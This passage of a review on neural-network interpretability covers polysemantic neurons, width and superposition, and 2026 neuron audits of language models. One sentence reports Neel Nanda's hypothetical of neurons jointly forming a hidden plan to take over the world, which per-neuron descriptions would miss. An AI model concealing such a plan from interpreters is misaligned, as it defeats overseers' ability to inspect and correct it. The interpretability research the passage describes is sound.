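This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Collisions are common because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. For the expected number of mixed neurons to fall below one, the layer needs more than n²/4 neurons, which is 16,384 for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000. A 90% chance of no mixing requires about 2.4n² neurons, or about 156,000 for 256 features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a similar number for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split another network's activations into features. It proves that with at least n² neurons, each of n features very probably starts with a neuron focused on it alone. That result gives a sufficient width for a different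 kind of network, so it supports the scale of the estimate but not the exact figure.

Adding neurons works quite well against incidental mixing in the model from *Incidental polysemanticity*, unless a researcher needs every neuron to be clean. With n features and m neurons, the share of features affected is about n/(2m), which halves each time the width doubles. With 16 neurons per feature, 97% of features have a neuron to themselves. The paper concludes that adding neurons is an unrealistic way to eliminate this kind of mixing, which is true of the last few collisions between features.

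### How much depends on the penalty and the data

Researchers also use L1 penalties to reduce mixing. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), a penalty that was too weak left more polysemantic neurons, and one that was too strong hurt task performance. In Lecomte and colleagues' network, however, the same kind of penalty puts pairs of features on single neurons and keeps them there.

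Without the L1 penalty, this hidden layer would have no privileged basis, and every neuron would have some weight for every feature, as the team pointed out in reply to a reader of their report. The penalty makes most neurons in this network readable, but it also fixes a few accidental pairs of features in place. The team also acknowledges that L1 penalties are uncommon in practice and aren't the main reason modern networks have a privileged basis.

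Noise may have a similar effect without an added penalty. Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues offer a likely reason in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*. They found that training with noise implicitly adds three terms to the loss, which lead neurons to fire sparsely and to specialise in the features that vary most. Redundancy is a different explanation of mixing. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates it with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Redundancy would spread a feature over many neurons, whereas the winner-take-all dynamic concentrates it in one, so the two effects should look different in a trained network.

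The assumption that features never occur together is more worrying. If two features with weights 1 and −1 are both present, their contributions cancel and the network outputs zero for both. A reader of the preliminary report predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently and often enough. The team agreed that the result depends on this assumption, but expected most unrelated features to occur together rarely. Neither side had tested the prediction. Training may only weakly favor separating rare features, since the expected error from sharing a neuron is just 0.0002 when each feature is present in 1% of inputs.

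*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows theoretically that sparse autoencoders mix features that often occur together, because training has to keep reconstruction error low while limiting activity. The features don't need to be positively correlated, as long as both are present often enough. A limit on activity can therefore fail to separate features that often occur together as well as those that never do, although the two results concern different networks.

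### Sharing neurons because it is faster to learn

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, describe mixing that does not depend on unlucky starting weights or a penalty. They trained a ReLU network with more hidden neurons than it needed and no regularisation. Each input named an item and one of three contexts, and every item appeared in every context. The network had to output the item's properties, some of which applied in all contexts and others in only one.

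To find out how the ReLU network handled the contexts, Jarvis and colleagues built a second network out of linear modules, with switches that control which modules are active on which inputs. They looked for switch settings that reproduced the ReLU network's loss throughout training. The matching network had one module that was active on every input and three that were each active in two of the three contexts. None of the ReLU network's neurons was specific to a single context, whereas a tidy solution would have a separate group of neurons for each. The modules also affected outputs that belonged to other contexts, and cancelled one another's errors.

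The networks mix features because modules that do so learn faster. In a linear module, the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between input and output. Jarvis and colleagues prove that removing inputs or outputs can never increase the strongest correlation, so a module that uses all of them learns at least as fast as one that uses only some. This accounts for the module that is always active. For the other modules, they narrowed the options down to modules active in one context or in two and compared them in simulation. The two-context version learned faster and, unlike the one-context version, matched the ReLU network.

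The tendency grew stronger with more contexts. In networks with three, four and five contexts, each context module was active in all but one context. The pattern remained after a second hidden layer was added, but the networks matched it less closely and their loss curves varied between runs.

It is debatable whether these neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that is active in every context except the third could be called a detector for "not the third context", which is one concept. Jarvis and colleagues stress that the sharing is structured and reflects what the contexts have in common. But a researcher looking for a neuron that represents a single context would not find one, and adding neurons would probably not help. A shared module learns faster because of the data it uses, regardless of how many neurons are idle.

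### Specialised neurons in clustered data

Training can also favour separation. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, used data that gives neurons little to share. In their main example, each input is a list of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers indicate the cluster, and the correct output depends on one of the next 25, a different one for each cluster. The last ten are irrelevant. The networks had 4,096 hidden neurons and were trained on 500,000 examples without cluster labels.

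Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its weights point almost entirely along the directions that matter for a single cluster (a score of at least 0.9 out of 1). They then measured how much of a specialised neuron's squared activation came from its own cluster. A specialised neuron can still respond to inputs from other clusters, because the number that determines the output in its own cluster also varies in all the others, where it is irrelevant.

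Multiplying their averages gives the share of active neurons that were specialised and had more than half of their squared activation in their own cluster. The active neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of total importance, which is calculated from the sizes of the weights. The harder datasets have 50 clusters with overlapping directions, and either one or three relevant directions per cluster. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons apply a nonlinear function to one weighted sum and multiply the result by another.

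| Activation function | 25 clusters | 50 clusters, one direction each | 50 clusters, three directions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10% | 22% | 24% |
| GELU | 36% | 49% | 56% |
| ReGLU | 42% | 75% | 95% |
| SwiGLU | 41% | 27% | 36% |

These shares are minimums, since the researchers did not score the firing of neurons whose weights were not specialised. Randomly oriented weights produced almost no specialised neurons, so even 10% is far above chance. But on every dataset, most active neurons in the ReLU network failed at least one of the two criteria, despite a width of 4,096. Changing the activation function at the same width made a large difference, although the comparison is imperfect because the number of active neurons also changed. In the 25-cluster experiment, the ReLU network had about 3,900 active neurons and the ReGLU network about 400, so the ReLU network had more neurons that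 met both criteria in absolute terms.

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove why specialisation begins in a ReLU network with very small starting weights and unlimited data. Early in training, every neuron's weights turn towards the directions of a single cluster. Directions that combine several clusters are unstable, and the neuron's starting weights determine which cluster it ends up with. With K clusters, K ln(K/η) neurons are enough for every cluster to get at least one neuron with probability 1 − η, which means 196 neurons for 25 clusters and a 99% probability.

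This number grows much more slowly than n² because in the clustered model each neuron ends up with one random cluster, and several neurons can have the same cluster without any mixing. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, each feature instead ends up on a random neuron, so two features can share one. However, the theorem covers only the direction of the weights early in training. In the 25-cluster experiment, just 16% of the ReLU network's active neurons were specialised after training.

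In all three studies, the networks had enough neurons, so the differences between the results come largely from the data and the training. In Lecomte and colleagues' data, features never occur together, so it is harmless when two of them share a neuron by accident. In Jarvis and colleagues' data, contexts have items and properties in common, so shared neurons learn faster. In Abedsoltan and colleagues' data, each cluster depends on different directions, which gives specialised neurons an advantage. Real data probably contain all of these patterns, in unknown proportions.

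### Telling accidents from scarcity

Mixed neurons alone don't show why features are mixed, so a better test is to count the features that the whole layer represents. Shi and colleagues measure superposition as the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can read back. If this ratio is above one, some features must overlap. For 256 features in 4,096 neurons it is 0.06, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the mixed neurons. The test is better at showing a shortage than at ruling one out, because researchers don't know all the features of a trained model, and a low count might only mean that they have missed most of them.

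Researchers could also train the same network several times from different starting weights. If sharing is accidental, the probability that a given pair of features shares a neuron is only 1/(2m) in a layer of m neurons, or 1 in 8,192 for a layer of 4,096. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation if the same pair shares a neuron in several networks. Scarcity would make some pairs more likely to share than others, since Scherlis and colleagues found that features of similar importance were more likely to be in superposition. But the sharing that Jarvis and colleagues found should also recur, because it follows from the structure of the task, so repetition wouldn't establish that scarcity was the cause.

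Changing the width can also help distinguish accidental sharing from sharing caused by a scarcity of neurons, if researchers track the same features across networks. Accidental sharing should halve with each doubling of the width, but under severe scarcity the overlap may not shrink at all, as in Elhage and colleagues' doubling experiment. Counting polysemantic neurons at each width would confuse the two causes, because new features can create new mixed neurons.

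*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes, as an untested idea, copying a neuron that mixes two features, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. The aim is for each copy to take over one of the features. In the paper's own model this would probably work only about half the time, because the loss does not favour separation and each feature would settle on one of the two copies at random. The operation is also a poor test of whether a scarcity of neurons caused the mixing, because it adds a neuron. Removing an idle neuron at the same time would keep the width constant. The paper leaves open whether anyone can identify the cause from the final weights alone, and whether most mixing in real networks is accidental.

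Evidence from language models does not yet show whether they mix features despite having neurons to spare. For each class of text in several datasets, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that activated most strongly. In IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, the selections for positive and negative reviews shared more than 60% of their neurons. Two random selections of this size would share 30% on average. But some of the overlap may come from the reviews' common subject and vocabulary, or from neurons that are highly active on any text. The study mentions limited capacity, the splitting of words into fragments and the starting weights as possible causes of mixing, but its measurement cannot distinguish between them. A neuron can also seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs that activate it merely contain the same word, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*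 (2026) points out.

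## The cat-and-car neuron and the 2026 audits of language-model neurons

When researchers invent the features themselves, they know for certain which neurons mix them. In a model trained on photographs or text, somebody has to look at the inputs that activate a neuron and judge whether they belong together. Much of the case for arbitrary mixing goes back to one such judgment, about neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a textbook example of a polysemantic neuron. They considered whether it might be detecting something that cats and cars share, but decided against this because images generated to activate it strongly contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

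The same researchers described a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in which a car detector fed into several neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This was the original example of superposition. Writers have used the cat-and-car neuron to introduce the idea to outsiders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), for instance, starts with that neuron, then covers the shortage of neurons and the toy networks.

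### From cats and cars to V shapes

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread both examples. Goodfire, the interpretability company where he now works, published the essay on its website as an informal working hypothesis. Cammarata had looked again at the grid of images that activate 4e:55, this time for a single feature they might share. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle, so he concluded that the neuron detects V shapes.

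Anyone can check this reading on new images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that it reacts to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes lower its activation. The pool tables and flames are good evidence because shape is all they have in common with cats or cars.

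The V shape probably doesn't fully explain the neuron, though. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. This is a weaker claim than that the neuron detects V shapes wherever they occur. The shape also doesn't obviously account for the cat legs in the 2020 description.

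Cammarata makes a similar case against the circuit with the dog neurons. Storing a car in a combination of dog neurons is useful only if a later neuron uses that combination, and he says none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. So a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars may be detecting their pose.

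Researchers couldn't interpret many of InceptionV1's neurons, and they found almost none in its last layer that made sense. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look even harder to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Better tools can't be the only reason, because the original architecture still produced messy late layers when he retrained it.

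If other researchers can reproduce this result, it is better evidence against the width explanation than the new reading of 4e:55. If both networks were the same size, a shortage of neurons can't explain why only one was messy. But "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgement, and he made it while arguing that networks are interpretable.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent mixing comes from a process he calls recursive generalization. A neuron that detects one thing starts to respond to something related, and that new response can lead to others in the same way. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its first and last triggers unrelated, even though each step between them makes sense.

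In superposition, by contrast, the features that share a neuron may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. Many other groupings would work almost equally well, so researchers can learn very little about the network from a neuron's particular mixture.

These accounts differ in what they predict:

- **During training**, recursive generalization adds responses that are close to existing ones. Superposition can add a response to anything that rarely occurs at the same time.
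- **In a smaller network**, recursive generalization gives neurons broader concepts, such as "car" in place of several types of car. Superposition gives them more unrelated ones.
- **In later layers**, superposition requires something that reads combinations of neurons, since no single neuron identifies the feature. Under recursive generalization, later neurons can use the neuron's output as it is.
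- **In a second network trained from different starting weights**, similar groupings should appear under recursive generalization, while many of the groupings produced by superposition should change.

Cammarata has some evidence on the first two predictions. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them grow into neighbouring concepts. He also trained the improved version at sizes differing by up to a factor of 300, and found all of them broadly legible, with coarser concepts in the smaller ones. The last prediction is less decisive than it looks, because superposition also favours some groupings over others.

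Recursive generalization relies on a loose sense of "related". A long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, and people are good at inventing such chains once they know both ends. The "iy" example is convincing because Cammarata describes the order in which the responses appeared. From the finished neuron alone, we couldn't tell whether he had discovered the link or invented it.

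Some links are easier to verify. In another passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr" in them, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". Decoding a string has only one right answer, so this link depends much less on the interpreter's imagination than a common theme would.

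### Counting neurons and poles

The audits cover neurons in the MLP layers of language models. These layers alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Cammarata had already tried to interpret MLP neurons on a large scale in 2023, in a project he started at OpenAI. The project examined GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what activated each neuron, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word). By the project's most generous measure, only 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable, meaning the predictions matched the real activations reasonably well.

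Cammarata has since re-examined the same model with newer AI tools. He judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The margin of error from sampling is only about four percentage points, and most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as one main meaning.

Cammarata and his colleagues counted "poles" instead of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be strongly positive or negative has two. They estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and they don't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

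Poles matter because Qwen3 uses SwiGLU neurons. If g and u are the two weighted sums in such a neuron, its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

The SiLU function leaves large positive values of g nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The first sum therefore works as a gate, and when the gate is open, the sign of u determines the sign of the activation a. The neuron then adds a·w to the vector that the model passes to later layers. The weights w are the same for every input, so the neuron's positive and negative poles change that vector in opposite directions.

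Counting poles separately is a reasonable way to describe what a neuron does but a poor way to test for superposition, because pairs of features in the toy networks shared a dimension by taking opposite signs. If a SwiGLU neuron detected the Titanic when positive and French verbs when negative, an audit of poles would count two clean poles, even though the neuron had two unrelated meanings. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how many whole neurons have a single meaning.

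| Model and year of audit | Units counted | What a unit had to do | Share that did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | Have a description that predicts its activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | Have one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles | Have one main job | Roughly 90% |

The table's 1.7% and 90% figures aren't comparable, as thezvi points out, so the difference between them doesn't show progress. GPT-2 XL's weights haven't changed since 2019, so the difference between the first two rows comes entirely from the tools and the test. The 2023 test was harder in one respect, because a neuron with a single meaning could still fail if GPT-4 described it badly or couldn't predict how strongly it would fire. However, a neuron with two meanings could pass if the description mentioned both. Between the second and third rows,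 the model and the unit both change.

### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the overall picture of interpretability.

Cammarata concedes much of the point about definitions. In a note to the Qwen3-32B figures, he says that the share of neurons with one job depends on the layer, on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it, and on what the auditor considers one thing. For instance, the model's Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a Donald Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Including weaker activations usually adds related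 concepts like these. Counting only strong activations, he estimates from relatively small samples that about 97% of neurons are free of arbitrary mixtures.

He also found mistakes that made neurons look worse than they were. The audit tool had listed some unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Audits can also make neurons look better than they are, because an auditor who expects to find one meaning may keep looking until something fits. One way to measure that bias is to give the same auditor random directions in activation space. A score of 90% for neurons would mean much less if random directions scored 80%.

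His main reply is that the exact definition matters very little. Whether an auditor counts similar idioms in two languages as one meaning or two makes no difference to how the network works. He thinks the important question is why meanings share a neuron. That is also the right question for the width explanation, which would still hold if neurons had many unrelated meanings but not if they had many closely related ones. However, this question shifts the dispute from what counts as one meaning to which meanings count as related.

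Looking at a neuron's effect on the model's output can reveal what seemingly unrelated activations have in common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a question about password-cracking software and in one about the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't reveal a link between these topics, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. In the paper's sample, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of cases or less.

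This finding supports Cammarata's view that some mixtures disappear when researchers look at them differently. But it doesn't settle whether the neuron has one meaning. The topics that activate the "John" neuron share only the name, so a researcher who used it to detect discussions of the Bible would also pick up discussions of password crackers.

#### The companion paper

The technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, then grouped the resulting circuits into "modes". This largely replaced the test of whether the texts that activate a neuron have similar meanings. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the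 rest. The others had few enough important modes to describe. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

They also tested their descriptions of the neurons, which AI agents wrote after experimenting on each one. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. The predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

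These tests go well beyond looking at a grid of examples, and the second is especially useful because it measures the effect on the model itself. But none of them requires a neuron to have only one meaning. A description such as "Colorado, and sometimes tornadoes" can predict activations very well. Random text is also an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with Colorado. Texts about Utah or Denver would better show whether the description is precise. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

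Nanda has another objection, which better definitions wouldn't resolve. Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks together form part of a plan to take over the world, and describing each neuron correctly wouldn't reveal that plan.

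The companion paper gives a partial answer. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of what those neurons contribute to ordinary prediction therefore comes from strong activations, which are also the ones the descriptions predict best. But loss is an average over a lot of text, so it would barely change if the weak activations mattered only in rare situations, which could include the dangerous ones Nanda has in mind.

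### What this means for width

If the audits are roughly right, unrelated concepts share neurons much less often than researchers believed, so there is less mixing to explain by a shortage of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published months before Cammarata's essay. They found that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. If models spread each concept over many unrelated neurons, the description should take far fewer features than neurons, provided the autoencoder had recovered those concepts.

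On this view, width would still matter because extra neurons would let a network make finer distinctions, though it wouldn't need them to separate cats from cars. Cammarata's small versions of InceptionV1 seem to have merged related features, with one neuron for many kinds of car. The small network may still perform worse, since it can no longer tell the types of car apart.

Cammarata also claims that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Qwen3-32B scored higher than GPT-2 XL in the audits, which is consistent with this claim but doesn't establish it. The two models also differ in training data and activation function (SwiGLU in Qwen3-32B, GELU in GPT-2 XL). In Abedsoltan and colleagues' experiments, changing the activation function alone made a large difference to the share of specialised neurons.

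*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the LessWrong contributor inneratom-ai (2026), offers a better comparison of sizes across 23 open models. It measures the share of neurons a model must keep on each token, starting with the most active, for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The share also fell in the other three families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. If neurons become narrower, we would expect this fall because each neuron matters on fewer tokens.

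Yet 21.5% is a large share, because if a model needs about a fifth of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is needed on about a fifth of all tokens, far more often than a neuron for the Titanic should be. Some neurons that are active nearly all the time could raise the average, but the figure suggests that many neurons in dense models either have broad roles or do useful work through weak activations, which are the hardest part of a neuron to describe. In their mixture-of-experts model, Tigges and colleagues needed only 7.8% of the neurons in the experts selected for each token, but they left one always-active expert untouched, so their result may not carry over to dense models.

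Larger models are also not necessarily easier to understand as a whole. Although the share fell, inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Each neuron may be easier to describe, but explaining a single prediction would involve many more of them.

Clean neurons wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each MLP layer, but the vector that carries their output to later layers has only 1,600 dimensions. Even if each neuron had only one meaning, their output directions couldn't all be at right angles, and the average neuron would have at most a quarter of a dimension to itself. Because 48 such layers write to the same vector, the overlap could be much greater. An audit of individual neurons can't measure this overlap, so a shortage of dimensions could still force concepts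 to interfere between layers even if it no longer explained mixed neurons well.

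## Changing the number of neurons: a layer compressed and networks widened

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, so comparing them is a weak test of what width does. Changing the number of neurons in one layer or network is a more direct test. Even then, either the number of weights or the number of connections per neuron has to change as well, so we have to check what else changed before attributing a result to width.

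### A sparse layer copied with an eighth of the neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compressed a layer whose neurons were already fairly easy to interpret. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each model has five layers, each with an MLP that maps one vector of 256 numbers to another. In the main model, every MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a rule called TopK keeps only the eight largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

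To measure how readable the neurons were, the team had GPT-4o-mini describe what activated a neuron, then use only that description to predict which of 20 new examples activated it. Half of them did. The average score over 100 random neurons was 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The team also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

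They then used distillation, training a new MLP (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the middle layer's MLP (the teacher) from the same inputs. The student was not trained to predict text. It had 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. Its final normalised error was 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect copy.

Because 8,192 neurons can't be paired one-to-one with 1,024, the team took all the inputs on which each teacher neuron was active, averaged each student neuron's activation over them, and scaled the averages to add up to 100%. Suppose a teacher neuron detects loud noises, and on those inputs three student neurons have average activations of 6, 3 and 1 while the others stay at zero. The three student neurons' shares are then 60%, 30% and 10%. A similar calculation in reverse shows which teacher neurons tend to be active when a student neuron is.

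On average, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of a teacher neuron's total, and about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of a student neuron's. For example, the four teacher neurons with the most influence on student neuron 310 respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and raise the probability of body parts, verbs, the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time, respectively. Korznikov and colleagues interpret this as demonstrating that compression produces superposition.

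#### How much mixing the matching shows

Compression accounts for only a small part of the seemingly severe mixing indicated by the figure of 150. The teacher is eight times as wide as the student, so if every teacher neuron had ended up on a single student neuron, each student neuron would have had eight teacher neurons. The remaining factor of about 20 arises because each teacher neuron is spread over many student neurons.

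Part of that spread comes from the method. Up to eight teacher neurons are active at once, so the student's average activation on loud noises also includes its response to whatever else is in those sentences, and even a perfect copy of the teacher would look mixed. If the eight active neurons were equally strong, the copy of the loud-noise neuron would account for only an eighth of the total activation. Reaching 80% would take at least seven neurons, or more if the other active neurons varied. The team used a random baseline to show that the student's structure was not due to chance. Matching the teacher to itself would show how much of the apparent mixing is real.

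Teacher neurons that often fire together also have similar shares among the student's neurons, but this result has the same problem. The distance between their shares averaged 0.29, against 0.44 for teacher neurons that tend not to fire together (0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap). Two teacher neurons that always fired together would have identical shares in any student, even one with a separate neuron for each, so the result can't show that the student merged features that occur together.

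The student's weights are better evidence that its neurons blend teacher neurons. For each student neuron, the team averaged the weights of the teacher neurons it matched, giving closer matches more influence, and compared the result with the student neuron's weights. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.60, against 0.15 after shuffling. The student neurons do blend teacher neurons, but a similarity of 0.60 means that the average accounts for only about 36% of the squared length of the student's weights.

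Shi and colleagues count blended features as superposition only if a decoder can recover them. The student only has to output 256 numbers, so it could represent several teacher neurons with similar effects as a single feature. Researchers could test this by training a decoder to predict, from the student's 1,024 activations, which of the 8,192 teacher neurons were active.

#### Narrowness or the missing limit

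The student is narrower than the teacher and has no limit on active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues did not train a student with only one of these changes, either 8,192 neurons without the limit or 1,024 neurons with it, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of narrowness from the effect of removing the limit. In a separate experiment, they trained a copy with 8,192 neurons and a limit of eight, which reached an error of about 0.01, but it also differs from the narrow student in both width and limit.

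The nearest thing to a control comes from whole language models that the team trained on the stories from scratch:

| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Readability score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scores 0.26 higher than the dense model with 1,024 neurons. Removing the sparsity limit at full width accounts for 0.20 of that difference. Cutting the width from 8,192 to 1,024 accounts for the other 0.06, which is small enough to be sampling error. The team credits sparsity rather than width for the sparse model's high score, which is hard to reconcile with blaming compression for the student's mixing. I would guess that a dense student with all 8,192 neurons would also be hard to read.

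This control is imperfect because the models learned from text instead of copying a layer, and all started from the same random seed. The score also measures how well a description predicts a neuron, so a neuron with one vague meaning could score as badly as one with several precise meanings. The effect of width might also be larger with the limit in place. The team trained a model with 1,024 neurons and a limit of eight and released it with the other 34 in the series, so anyone could score it and fill in the missing row.

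In the table, the dense model with 1,024 neurons predicted text about as well as the sparse one with 8,192. For this small model, gaining readability through the limit therefore took about eight times as many neurons at equal performance. The figure is rough because the team only tried widths that were powers of two times 256. Elhage and colleagues guessed that this factor would be well above 1.

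### What ordinary networks do with extra neurons

A 32-fold increase in width raised the dense models' score from 0.565 to 0.667, a small gain for so much added width. Older experiments on image classifiers were no more encouraging. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 256 units to 768. Accuracy barely changed. The layer detected many more distinct concepts, but a larger number of detectors doesn't show whether a smaller share of units mixed concepts.

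In a classifier of handwritten digits, more width made single neurons harder to interpret. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) generated images that activated either single neurons or whole patterns of activity in a layer. In the narrow network, both kinds of image were equally interpretable. In the wide one, only the images for whole patterns made sense. *Frivolous Units* (2019) used a cruder measure, the smoothness of such images, and found differences between narrow and wide networks, but neither was consistently more interpretable across layers.

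Wide networks also learn different features from narrow ones. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, pooled the neurons of many narrow networks and tried to reconstruct a wide network's activations from weighted sums of theirs. The reconstruction was less accurate than one from a second wide network, even when the narrow networks had as many weights in total as the wide one. This comparison measures which features a layer can express, not how those features are distributed across its neurons, but the result is consistent with the finding that toy networks used extra dimensions for new features.

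Some extra neurons contribute very little. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks to add numbers modulo 31, as on a clock with 31 hours, and varied the width from 32 to 2,048. The effective number of neurons, which is lower when a few neurons contribute most, rose only 11-fold, from 30 to 332, while width rose 64-fold. Accuracy was at least 96% throughout. A modified learning rule that evened out the neurons' contributions brought almost all 2,048 into use. So we can't assume that training will spread features over every available neuron.

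#### Extra neurons that run only when needed

Elhage and colleagues suggested mixture-of-experts models as a way to add neurons with little extra computation. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared such models with dense ones in *The Expert Strikes Back*. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX code, they found the neuron whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept. They then trained a simple classifier on that neuron alone, and others on up to 64 neurons.

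Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons detected concepts better in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models with a similar number of parameters per token. The advantage was smaller in Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts at a time, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. They also compared two models with about seven billion parameters in total: OLMoE, which uses about one billion per token, and the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of them. OLMoE did better, so they credit the selective use of experts rather than the total number of parameters. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) used the same kind of classifier and found a similar advantage over dense models.

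However, this comparison favours mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also reported the best expert for each concept, which gave these models many more chances to score well. And a neuron that detects French well in this test might also detect something else, because the classifier only has to separate tokens with the concept from tokens without it. The results make Elhage and colleagues' suggestion more plausible, but they don't show that the neurons have single meanings.

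### Splitting neurons without adding weights

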